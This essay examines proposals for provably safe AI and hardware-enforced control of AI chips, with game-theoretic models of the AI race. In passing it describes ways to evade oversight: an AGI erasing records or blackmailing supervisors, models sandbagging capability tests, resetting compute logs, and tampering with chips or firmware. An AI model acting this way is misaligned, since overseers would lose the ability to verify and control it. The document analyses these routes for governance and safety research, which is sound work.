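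A system with a perfectly accurate predictor can also lose customers by rejecting their requests. Bengio says that when a description of harm has several interpretations, the predictor will be less certain and the system will probably reject the request. LawZero is still researching agents built on top of the predictor, and the safety argument doesn't cover them. Bengio would teach the predictor to act from records of what other agents did, without the reinforcement learning that companies now use, but nobody has yet shown how well this works at scale.

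LawZero plans to train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also wants to retrain larger existing models, which would be more competent but would lose the mathematical guarantee. Bengio estimates that building a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it aims to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The podcast introduction, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, mentions critics who think Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter because frontier AI is advancing so fast and costs so much to match.

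Bengio believes that most companies would choose a system that was both safe and capable because it would benefit them commercially. He still supports regulation, since he expects some companies to do the wrong thing even when a safe way exists.

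## The view that proof of safety should be compulsory

Bengio thinks most companies would choose a safe system if it were also capable. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, don't want to depend on that. They saw companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can think as well as people can, and little sign that the regulations governments were drafting would withstand the pressure. Even a careful company can't control what others do with its work. Somebody leaked one of Meta's language models within a week of academics getting access to it. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want governments to require all providers of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that it won't run code without a proof that the code meets agreed safety standards.

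Their case for proof over better testing assumes an adversary cleverer than we are. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that a statement has a proof if it holds in every situation the axioms allow. They reason that, because a computer has finitely many states, any safety property without a proof can be violated, and a capable enough AI may find out how. This is a fair point about mathematical descriptions of computers, but the theorem guarantees only that a proof exists, and the shortest one may be far too long for anyone to find. The mandate could therefore ban a safe system because nobody had managed to prove it safe.

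Tegmark and Omohundro accept that safety could be very expensive. They put world output in 2023 at $105 trillion and ask whether survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion.

### How a chip would refuse unproven code

The scheme has five steps:

1. People agree on a specification. AI can help them notice what they have left out, but the decision stays with humans.
2. An AI system writes a program together with a proof that the program meets the specification. This is proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis.
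3. A checker in the hardware reads the program and the proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the chip runs the program. Otherwise it refuses.
5. Further rules, which the authors call provable meta-contracts, control any change to the specification. A meta-contract might lay down a voting procedure, and the hardware would reject an update that had not gone through it.

Tegmark and Omohundro call a chip like this provably compliant hardware. The AI may write the program and the proof but never the checker, so nobody has to trust the AI. They expect AI to make the second step practical by splitting large proofs into small ones. If the number of candidate proofs doubles with each added symbol, splitting a 40-symbol proof into two 20-symbol proofs cuts the search from about a trillion candidates to about two million.

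They also expect that most of the powerful systems people deploy this way will not be neural networks, because language models look too messy inside to verify. Neural networks would discover how to do a task, and AI would then turn that knowledge into ordinary code. They argue that the code need not perform any worse, because the strength of neural networks lies in learning.

If that were right, one of the largest parts of the alignment tax would disappear. But someone would first have to extract the code from the neural network. One route is for the AI to write down everything it knows as a program. The paper concedes that an AI able to do this may already have to be an AGI, and some researchers think that would be too late. The other route is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers or a second AI study how a trained network works. Three years after the paper appeared, the leading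 models are still neural networks.

### Drug approval and provable contracts

Tegmark and Omohundro compare their rule with drug approval. A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must first satisfy experts appointed by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which draws a great deal of money into clinical trials. Tegmark and Omohundro expect a similar rule to draw money into AI safety, but they would have hardware enforce it.

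A larger difference between drug approval and compulsory proof is the evidence each requires. The FDA looks at statistics from trials, accepts side effects when the benefits outweigh them, and can use judgement when a case is unusual. A proof checker can only check a proof against a formal specification. Tegmark says in his talk *Provably Safe AI* that he uses "provable" to mean that the laws of physics rule the harm out, not in the weak sense of persuading a judge. Drug approval relies on proof in the weak sense. The comparison is a good argument for making the seller produce the evidence, but it does little to show that the evidence should be a mathematical proof.

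Omohundro's 2025 essay *Regulating AGI* argues that the ordinary legal remedy, suing whoever caused the harm, will stop working. A court needs to know which AI did the damage and who was responsible. An AGI that can break into computers could erase the records, and anyone can modify a downloadable model and run it anonymously. Omohundro also has little faith in human supervisors, because they think too slowly and an AGI could bribe or blackmail them.

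His alternative is the provable contract, a generalisation of the "smart contracts" that automate cryptocurrency payments. A provable contract states its rules in a formal language, and secure hardware or a blockchain enforces them. A delivery drone's contract might bar it from the airspace around an airport. The AI would propose a route and a proof that it stays outside that airspace, and the drone would take off only if the proof was valid.

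The 2023 paper already included such contracts, but the later essay relies on them much more, which changes what the AI developer has to prove. As with Dalrymple's gatekeeper, the proof is about the route rather than the neural network that planned it.

Omohundro suggests that bodies like the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could write contracts for general use, with AI translating existing manuals into formal rules. Formal text is four to ten times as long as the original, so a 500-page safety manual would become 2,000 to 5,000 pages, and someone would have to check that they still meant the same thing.

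### The milder claim about who has to show what

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, ask for less. They think developers should have to show a quantitative guarantee of safety above some threshold of risk, however the requirement is enforced. Suppose tests of a new model have found nothing alarming, but nobody can put a limit on the chance of a disaster. The developer may release the model if a regulator has to demonstrate danger before it can act, but not if the developer has to demonstrate safety.

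A regulator could enforce this rule by refusing a licence, so enforcement wouldn't need special chips. The rule would still face the sceptics' objection that much of what people use AI for has no specification.

### The nearest thing engineers have proposed

Dalrymple also had the original idea for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, and ARIA commissioned a three-part study of it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor called the guarantee processor. This processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, read the data and instructions passing in each direction, and sign statements about what the chip had done. The owner could show those statements to a regulator without revealing the model. If the parties also wanted enforcement,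 the guarantee processor could stop the chip when it broke a rule.

A guarantee processor could check roughly where its chip is, how much computing went into training a model, whether the developer ran a required safety test, and whether a model is running only on approved machines. Of these checks, counting the computing has been worked out in the most detail. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a design in which each guarantee processor keeps a log of every chip whose work could have influenced its data, with the highest number of operations reported for each. The processor attaches this log to everything it sends. The receiver adds any chips missing from its own log and, for chips already listed, keeps the larger number.

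Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. The log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, a total of 3,000. With a single running total, A would add B's figure of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. A log covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data the chips already exchange.

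A developer might try to cheat by taking a half-trained model out of the system and feeding it back in as new data, which would reset the count. Petrie and Aarne propose holding unexplained data for a set period before the chips could use it. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month wait, a developer would need about two and a half years to reach 10²⁷ this way.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge limits to what the guarantee processor could check. If somebody uses an AI to look for security holes in a program, the processor cannot determine whether that person wants to repair them or exploit them. A developer could also train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and detecting this without exposing private details is very hard. All of these checks are about the computation, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro want proof about its effects. A guarantee processor can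 run general-purpose programs, so it could presumably run a proof checker too, but somebody would have to supply the specification.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working version might cost an outside team between $10 million and $100 million to develop. Their figures for the separate projects add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. They don't forecast the price per chip, but they roughly guess that AI companies could tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with high-level support. Some designs might exceed 5%. Encrypting all the traffic on the fast links between chips would use about 3% of an Nvidia H100's computing power, and encrypting everything that moves in and out of its memory would use about 11%.

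None of this hardware is close to mass production. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027 and mentioned an existing prototype that measures power use. But Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classed FlexHEG and hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without working prototypes. Three months later, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) repeated the judgement that such enforcement mechanisms are mostly policy proposals rather than buildable designs.

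### What the law asked for in late 2026

No major AI law requires a formal proof of safety. The table sets out what five American and European measures ask for instead.

| Measure | Who supplies the evidence | What they must supply |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models that count as posing systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Model evaluations, including adversarial tests; assessment and mitigation of systemic risks; reports of serious incidents |
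| California's SB 53 | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | A published safety framework, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, reports of critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Published safety protocols, and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Chip Security Act (a bill) | Exporters of advanced AI chips | A way to verify whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination |
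| US pre-release access framework | Developers of the most capable models, nominally by choice | Access for government testing up to 30 days before release |

Under the first three, developers mainly assess risks, describe their precautions and report what goes wrong. SB 53 lets each company choose the thresholds at which it would consider a model dangerous, so a company can comply without putting an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe. The computing figure that brings a model under the EU Act also comes from the developer. Ansari points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on companies to report their own computing figures, and none has an independent technical means of checking them.

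The Chip Security Act would regulate hardware, but its aim is to stop smuggling. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The mechanism could be as simple as periodic inspections of the buyer's premises. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that owners who expect an inspection could move the evidence first. A tougher option would have the chip signal its location. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's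 Doubts* (2026).

Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, has also wanted something closer to a chip that refuses to run software without proof of safety. Reuters reported in May 2025 that he planned to have regulators write rules for chips that would not start up without a proper export licence. But the chip would check for a licence, which the government could grant without any evidence about the software.

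The bill was close to becoming law in early December. It is one of three that lawmakers have been considering for the annual defence act. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee supported the measures. His was the last approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The main bill of the three would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, whatever software the buyer meant to run.

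The pre-release framework comes from an executive order of 2 June 2026. It relies on classified benchmark tests, according to *Technical Blueprint Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure*, a paper by Eclypsium, which sells hardware security. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The government can evidently stop a release, but it has not told developers what they would need to prove to avoid this.

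### Chips already sold, and tampering

If a government passed Tegmark and Omohundro's mandate, manufacturers might need one to four years to change all the leading chip designs, by Petrie and Aarne's estimate. Another 2.7 to 3.9 years would pass before older chips were no longer useful for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Some protections could arrive sooner as add-on components or changes to the firmware (the chip's low-level code), but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that older chips will run for years with limited guarantees or none.

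The research group Epoch AI found that the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips was doubling every ten months. If that continued and every new chip complied, the chips sold before the mandate would make up about 19% of the total after two years and 8% after three. Their shrinking share would matter a lot to a company training the largest models, but less to somebody running a small model, because the old chips would still work as well as before. Petrie and colleagues say their approach could govern only the frontier. Omohundro worries about small downloadable models that run on ordinary consumer devices. Provable contracts handle these better than a chip mandate does, since a drone can be built to require a proof whatever computer the request comes from.

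Owners may also attack the chips. Tegmark and Omohundro would like a proof that the hardware can detect every physically possible attack. On detecting one, the hardware would erase its keys or disable itself. They admit that this creates a new weakness, because an enemy could trigger the self-destruct mechanism on purpose. Bayesian Investor (2023), a blogger who reviewed their paper, noted that a theorem prover may not be able to observe the hardware well enough, but considered this relatively minor.

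Petrie and Aarne conclude that national governments can probably break into today's best secure enclosures, though nobody knows how much each break-in would cost. An AI chip is also harder to seal than the small security devices that engineers have protected so far, because a Blackwell chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to pass through the enclosure's wall or be carried out by air or liquid. Firmware is even weaker, because an attacker who disturbs the voltage at the exact moment when an unprotected chip checks a signature may be able to make it accept forged code.

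Ansari thinks governments should settle for tamper evidence, meaning that inspectors can tell afterwards that somebody has opened the hardware. This is a sensible standard for checking whether a company kept to its declared training limits. It isn't enough for Tegmark and Omohundro's purpose, because their chip has to stop dangerous code before it runs, and tamper evidence would only reveal the failure afterwards.

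### Who writes the rules, and who can change them

Even a perfect chip would enforce only what the specification covers. Tegmark and Omohundro are most convincing when the rule is short, such as their example that nobody should gain access to a computer without valid credentials. They recommend starting with specifications like this and leaving "don't drive humanity extinct" for later. But a program can satisfy the rule about credentials and still help someone design a pathogen, so some dangerous systems would comply with a mandate built on the easy specifications. Bayesian Investor accepts that humans can choose the safety properties for AI of roughly human ability, but thinks that more advanced systems would soon require an AI-generated approximation of what humanity would want. People would then have to trust an AI with the specification, the only part of the scheme reserved for humans.

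Whoever can change the rules has power over everyone who uses the chips. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computing would have significant potential for abuse, and they suggest requiring several major states to approve each rule. In Petrie and Aarne's version, the chip accepts an update only if at least k of n named parties have signed it. If five of seven governments had to sign, any three could block a new rule.

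Blocking an update is harmless as long as the chips keep working under the old rules. But Petrie and Aarne also consider making chips stop unless they receive a new licence every few months, so that owners can't ignore updates. If renewal also took five signatures, three governments could shut down every chip in the system by declining to sign. Petrie and Aarne propose a minimum level of performance that no one can revoke, but if someone later found a security flaw in that minimum version, nobody could fix it without the owner's cooperation. Ansari expects many states to refuse any arrangement that lets others switch off their computers. A single country would face a similar problem at home, where its government would hold all the signatures.

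Petrie and colleagues suggest using the chips only to report and never to enforce, which would give governments no new power to coerce anyone. But this would give up the distinctive feature of Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, which is to make violations physically impossible rather than rely on fear of the courts. Because of that feature, an owner wrongly blocked by the chip could only wait for the rules to change.

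### If no useful system can pass

Applying the 2023 rule to all AI today would amount to a ban, because no developer of a leading model could produce the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro might welcome a pause, since they say control over chips could also be used to slow the advance of frontier AI. The public would give up existing products for provably safe ones that might never arrive.

Lawmakers would then face heavy pressure to grant exemptions or to weaken the specification until existing products passed, which is a familiar risk with compulsory certification. A weakened specification could be worse than no mandate, because buyers would assume certified products were safe. A gentler penalty might relieve some of the pressure. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* proposes chips that slow an AI down by degrees, whereas most earlier proposals either allow it to run or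 forbid it. A government could let unproven systems run slowly and proven ones run at full speed, although a slow system can still do harm.

The alternative is to demand proof only where somebody can already write the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, and they ask for requirements in proportion to the risk. Making Omohundro's approved list for DNA synthesisers compulsory, for example, would not affect chatbots or depend on a new generation of AI chips. Dalrymple and colleagues' threshold could work similarly if regulators set it separately for each use. Narrow mandates like these are much more likely to be workable than a rule for every powerful chip. They would also leave most unrestricted AI on the market.

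## The view that rivals could agree to require it

A government's mandate binds only the companies it can reach. If proof makes AI slower or less useful, a country that requires it loses ground to countries that don't, so every government has a reason to wait for the others. In the first version of *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple argued that rivals could avoid this problem by accepting the requirement together. He also thought the agreement could be in their interest even if guaranteed-safe AI fell far short of unrestricted AI.

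Dalrymple's argument has four conditions. Scientists would have to agree that there is a workable way to use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Those systems would eventually have to defend humanity against rogue AI well enough that people could safely release unrestricted superhuman AI. This would have to take less than 15 years, and until then guaranteed-safe AI would have to yield more than 5% of the value that unrestricted AI could have produced. Dalrymple claimed that meeting these conditions would create "a new, cooperative Nash equilibrium" between the countries and companies at the frontier. They would give up most of AI's value for some years in return for a much better chance of enjoying all of it afterwards.

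### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect, although they would both be better off if they both cooperated. Promising to cooperate doesn't help, because each player would gain by breaking its promise.

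In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, or each can catch a rabbit alone. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* gives a version in which each hunter gets 3 if both hunt the stag and 1 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts rabbits, that hunter gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Each hunter does best by matching the other's choice. As *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* explains, this game has two equilibria, and both players prefer the one with the stag. They need confidence in each other more than they need punishment for cheating.

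Dalrymple's claim is that guaranteed-safe AI could turn the AI race from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

### Dalrymple's two-player model

Two players each choose between guaranteed-safe and unrestricted AI. The value that a safe player retains depends on the competitiveness fraction, a₀, and on the number of years, T, for which the restriction lasts:

a = a₀(1 − gᵀ) + gᵀ

Here g is a discount factor, which makes a pound next year worth slightly less than a pound now. Dalrymple sets it at 1/1.0533, based on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate of 5.33% when he wrote. gᵀ is the share of all future value that arrives after the restriction ends.

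In his main example, guaranteed-safe AI delivers 16.9% of the value of unrestricted AI for 10 years. With this discount factor, 59.5% of the total value arrives after year 10, and the players keep all of it. They also keep 16.9% of the other 40.5%, which is another 6.8% of the total, so the retained value, a, is about 66%.

Dalrymple also assumes the following:

- Unrestricted AI has a 50% chance of causing an accident that ruins everyone, and guaranteed-safe AI has a 0.6% chance.
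- Players who make the same choice are equally likely to win the race. A player who chooses safety alone wins 5% of the time.
- Winning with unrestricted AI is worth 1 if there is no accident, and an accident is worth 0 to both players.
- The loser keeps 10% of the value if the winner used unrestricted AI, and at least 99% if the winner used guaranteed-safe AI, because Dalrymple expects the safe project to share its benefits.

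These assumptions give four expected payoffs. If both players choose safety, each gets about 0.66 (0.994 × 0.663 × 0.995, where 0.995 is the average of the winner's and loser's shares). If both choose unrestricted AI, half of the races end in an accident and a player averages 0.55 in the rest, so the expected payoff is about 0.28.

If only one player chooses safety, the unrestricted player wins 95% of the time and avoids an accident in half of those wins, which contributes 0.475. The 5% of races it loses to the safe player add 0.033, for a total of 0.51. The safe player gets 0.033 from its own wins and 0.048 from its share of what the unrestricted player achieves by winning, for a total of 0.08.

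| A's choice | A's payoff if B chooses safety | A's payoff if B chooses unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed-safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Unrestricted | 0.51 | 0.28 |

This is a stag hunt, in which each side does best by matching the other's choice. If the other side chooses safety, choosing safety too has a payoff of 0.66, against 0.51 for unrestricted AI. If the other side chooses unrestricted AI, doing the same has a payoff of 0.28, against 0.08 for safety. Even someone who cares only about accidents gains little by choosing safety alone, since it reduces the chance of one only from 50% to about 47.5%.

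### How sure a player would have to be

An equilibrium is an outcome that players have no reason to leave once they are there. Whether they get there depends on what they expect of each other. If A thinks B will choose safety with probability p, safety is the better choice for A when

0.66p + 0.08(1 − p) > 0.51p + 0.28(1 − p)

This simplifies to p > 0.20/0.35, or about 57%. Dalrymple does not state this threshold, but it follows from his payoffs. A player who thinks its rival has a 50% chance of choosing safety should therefore race, because racing has a slightly higher expected payoff (0.39, compared with 0.37 for choosing safety).

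The required confidence rises steeply as systems become less competitive. The table applies Dalrymple's formulas to five cases. Elsewhere in the thesis, he describes the first case as how people saw the prospects in 2024, and the third as how he hoped they would see them after a successful programme. The last column is not in the thesis.

| Years of restriction | Competitiveness fraction | Retained value | Game | Confidence a player needs |
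|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 0.23 | Deadlock: both prefer racing to joint safety | No level is enough |
| 15 | 5% | 0.49 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 13 | 6% | 0.54 | Stag hunt | 87% |
| 10 | 16.9% | 0.66 | Stag hunt | 57% |
| 5 | 16.9% | 0.81 | Stag hunt | 40% |

The headline figures of 5% and 15 years therefore fall just outside what the model allows, because the retained value has to exceed about 0.505. At 5%, the restriction could last about 14 years, and a 15-year restriction would need a fraction of about 9%. Near this limit, cooperation is an equilibrium only if each player is almost certain that the other will cooperate, which seems a lot to expect of geopolitical rivals.

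Duration also matters much more than competitiveness. If the restriction lasts 13 years or less, the model remains a stag hunt even with a competitiveness fraction of zero. The players could agree to use no advanced AI at all, as long as their researchers still made the technology safe on schedule. The 5% therefore does little to make cooperation rational in this model. That result comes mainly from the assumption that all of AI's value becomes available, at little risk, after T years.

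A lower discount rate also reduces the confidence required. Dalrymple considers a rate of 1% as an alternative for the distant future, and at that rate the 10-year case requires a confidence of only about 32%. A government that plans for future generations might accept this rate, but a company that has to repay investors, or a politician facing an election, probably wouldn't.

### Where the result depends on the assumptions

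Dalrymple chose the 50% accident risk to express ignorance. With only two possible outcomes, an estimate of 50% has the smallest worst-case error. That choice is reasonable, but the conclusion depends heavily on it. In the main example, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the accident risk of unrestricted AI is below about 34%. This threshold, too, follows from the payoffs but isn't in the text. At a risk of 20%, a player who races against a safe rival gets 0.79, compared with 0.66 for joint safety. Above about 93%, safety is the better choice whatever the rival does.

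Many experts believe the risk is well below 34%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites data from more than 2,700 AI researchers, 38% to 51% of whom put the chance of a disaster on the scale of extinction or permanent loss of control at 10% or more. So about half or more put it below 10%.

Dalrymple's model also gives both players the same belief about the risk. Suppose instead that A puts the risk at 50% and B at 10%. B does better with unrestricted AI whatever A does. If A knows this, its best reply is to race as well, because racing gives it a payoff of 0.28 rather than 0.08. One confident player is enough to restart the race, however worried the other is, so a programme that aims at cooperation would have to persuade the least worried player.

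On the other hand, Dalrymple's model understates how bad an accident could be. It gives an accident the same value as getting nothing from AI, so human extinction counts as no worse than missing out on a useful technology. Suppose instead that an accident is worse than getting nothing, which is still worth 0, and that the accident risk is 15%. The main example then becomes a stag hunt again if an accident is more than about 1.3 times as bad as winning is good. Anyone who takes extinction seriously would readily accept that an accident is that bad.

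Roussel and colleagues reach a similar result with a different model, in which two states decide whether to pause work on superintelligence or race towards it. A race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the cost of a catastrophe can exceed the value of winning. For evenly matched states in a race where the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about technology, their formulas imply three ranges:

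- If a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, racing is the only stable outcome.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states face a problem of trust, as in a stag hunt.
- Above that, each state pauses regardless of its rival.

If one state is well ahead, a fourth outcome is possible, in which the leader pauses and the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. Dalrymple's model can't produce this outcome because its players are identical.

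#### More than two players

There are more than two developers at the frontier, and each additional one makes an agreement harder. Dalrymple's model can be roughly extended to more players by assuming that one player who races spoils safety for everyone and that the payoffs stay the same. With five players, each would have to be about 87% confident that each of the other four won't race to be 57% confident that none of them will.

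In most formal models, having more competitors makes the outcome worse. Gan (2026) concludes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that each laboratory races harder when there are more of them, provided that the total hazard from a given amount of research doesn't depend on how many laboratories share it. Each laboratory gains by finishing earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds.

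#### A fixed chance of winning

In Dalrymple's model, a lone safe player wins 5% of races whether its system is worth 5% or 95% as much as its rival's. The model therefore leaves out one of the main benefits of a lower alignment tax, a better chance of winning. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, instead make each player's chance of winning equal to its share of total performance. If the competitiveness fraction measures performance, a safe system at 5% of its rival's level would win about 4.8% of the time, close to Dalrymple's 5%. A safe system at 16.9% of its rival's level would win 14.5% of the time, and the confidence a player needs would fall from 57% to about 51%.

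The change is much larger for better systems. With a 10-year restriction and a fraction above about 45%, safety would be the better choice whatever the rival did, so no agreement would be necessary. Combining the two models this way is only illustrative, since a system's share of economic value may be a poor guide to its chance of winning a race. But it suggests that improving guaranteed-safe AI beyond the minimum would be worth much more than Dalrymple's model implies.

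#### Sharing the benefits

The promise that a losing player keeps 99% of the value is also essential. In the main example, if a player expects less than about 49% of the winner's value when its rival wins with guaranteed-safe AI, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. The rivals would therefore need to agree on both how to make AI safe and how to divide the gains. A proof certificate can show that a system obeys its specification, but not that its owner will share the proceeds, unless the specification requires sharing.

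### What other models of the race add

Some researchers doubt that the race can be a stag hunt. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that slows down alone therefore becomes less secure, and every state cuts safety to the minimum. This result follows almost directly from the definition of security, which leaves out any disaster that both states would suffer. Some defence ministries may still think of security this way.

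*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) raises a more interesting objection, that in its model of the AI race, a player who waits does nothing to reduce the chance of catastrophe because the rival carries on. The severity of the disaster therefore has no effect on when the players deploy their systems. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that doesn't attack helps to keep the peace, and a more destructive war makes attacking less attractive. In Dalrymple's model, too, a lone safe player barely reduces the risk. The disagreement is about whether players can act together, which in his model cuts the risk from 50% to 0.6%.

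Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that continuously adjust their speed and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the danger grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of the research. When the danger is low, the firms always race. At intermediate levels, racing and holding back are both equilibria, and at high levels racing is no longer one. Fudenberg and Koh find the same progression as in Dalrymple's model, for firms that care only about profit. Faster safety research and more patient firms both favour restraint.

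#### Small cuts to safety, and what rivals should know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each AI team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. "Enmity", e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

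If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each sets its safety at μ/(en), capped at 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, safety is 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk to zero, because neither gains enough from winning to justify lowering its safety. This supports Dalrymple's emphasis on shared benefits, which would reduce enmity.

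In the same model, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut safety. Yet Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices.

The difference seems to come from timing. Teams in the older model choose once and can't react, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take, while firms that can see and respond to each other's moves can also use it to keep each other in check. An agreement that lasted ten years would be closer to the second case. Proof certificates might also avoid part of the problem by letting rivals check compliance without learning how capable each other's systems are. But rivals would still need some way to know that no uncertified system was running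 elsewhere.

#### When regulation would help

In *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask when outside rules would improve on what developers choose. In their model, developers copy strategies that have done well. Ignoring safety makes development s times as fast but brings a probability p of disaster. In a short race for a large prize, developers as a group are better off being safe if p > 1 − 1/s, but safe behaviour spreads by itself only if p > 1 − 1/(3s).

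If cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk is between the two, developers would benefit from a rule requiring safe practices but won't adopt them without one. Above 78% they hardly need the rule, and below 33% it would do them more harm than good. Dalrymple assumes a risk of 50%, which is in the range where a rule helps.

A large alignment tax raises these thresholds. If guaranteed-safe development took ten times as long, they would be 90% and 97%, so developers would be better off without the rule at any risk below 90%. Han and colleagues would call such a rule over-regulation, but they count only the developers' own payoffs. A disaster would also harm people outside the race, and a government should count that harm.

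Long races, where the final prize is far off, are more promising. Developers who start safely and then copy their rival's last move can keep unsafe behaviour rare, even if monitoring is weak. In a short race, a developer who behaves unsafely in the first round wins before anyone can respond. Han and colleagues infer that telling people AGI is about to arrive could speed up the race and weaken safety. That hurts the prospects for an agreement in 2026, when many people at the leading companies expect AGI soon.

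#### Changing the price of computing power

Governments could also influence the race without an agreement on proofs. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Spending more on safety raises the odds of avoiding disaster, but raising performance may lower them, because more capable systems are harder to make safe. The parameter θ measures the strength of this effect and is close to a measure of the alignment tax.

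For identical developers, more expensive computing power makes the outcome safer only if θ exceeds α/β, where α and β describe how strongly safety and performance respond to extra computing. Suppose α and β both equal 0.5 and θ is 2. If a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance, the odds of safety fall by about 29%, for example from an 80% chance of a safe outcome to 74%. A tax on chips would then help. If θ were below 1, the tax would make the outcome less safe, because developers would cut back on safety more than the lower performance justified.

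For guaranteed-safe AI, θ could be high or low. If the proofs become much harder as systems improve, θ is high and expensive chips give more time. If AI makes proofs and world models easy to produce, θ is low and abundant computing power helps.

Another option is to subsidise one developer to help it win. In this model, a large enough subsidy brings the probability of disaster close to zero, since the favoured developer gets so far ahead that it can be careful without losing its lead. Small subsidies can reduce safety by making rivals take less care in order to keep up. Even helping the more cautious developer often reduces safety unless it is much more cautious than its competitors. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims numerically at many settings but did not prove them. The claim about large subsidies also depends on a prize of fixed size, so it may fail if a developer gains from better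 performance whether or not it has competitors. With that caveat, the results give governments reason to be wary of backing a well-intentioned national champion as a way to avoid negotiations.

### How ARIA changed course

ARIA's programme was partly an attempt to change what the players believed. In 2024, Dalrymple described the prevailing view as being that guaranteed-safe AI would take 30 years of research and deliver 3% of the value. That belief produces the deadlock in the first row of the table. He hoped that successful demonstrations would change the game to a stag hunt. The certified controller planned for the machine-learning strand was to be the most important evidence.

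ARIA's plans for international work reflected the same aim. It would publish the modelling and proof tools openly, so that rivals could check certificates from each other's AI systems against internationally agreed rules. It would keep the machine-learning research in a secure facility, because methods for making AI reliably follow any specification could also help someone with a harmful one. ARIA would encourage the research team to share safety information with partner organisations abroad. But for joint workshops and other collaboration, Dalrymple looked mainly to countries whose researchers are exempt from a British security-vetting scheme. Those countries do not include China, the rival whose agreement mattered most, so the early collaboration would have left it out.

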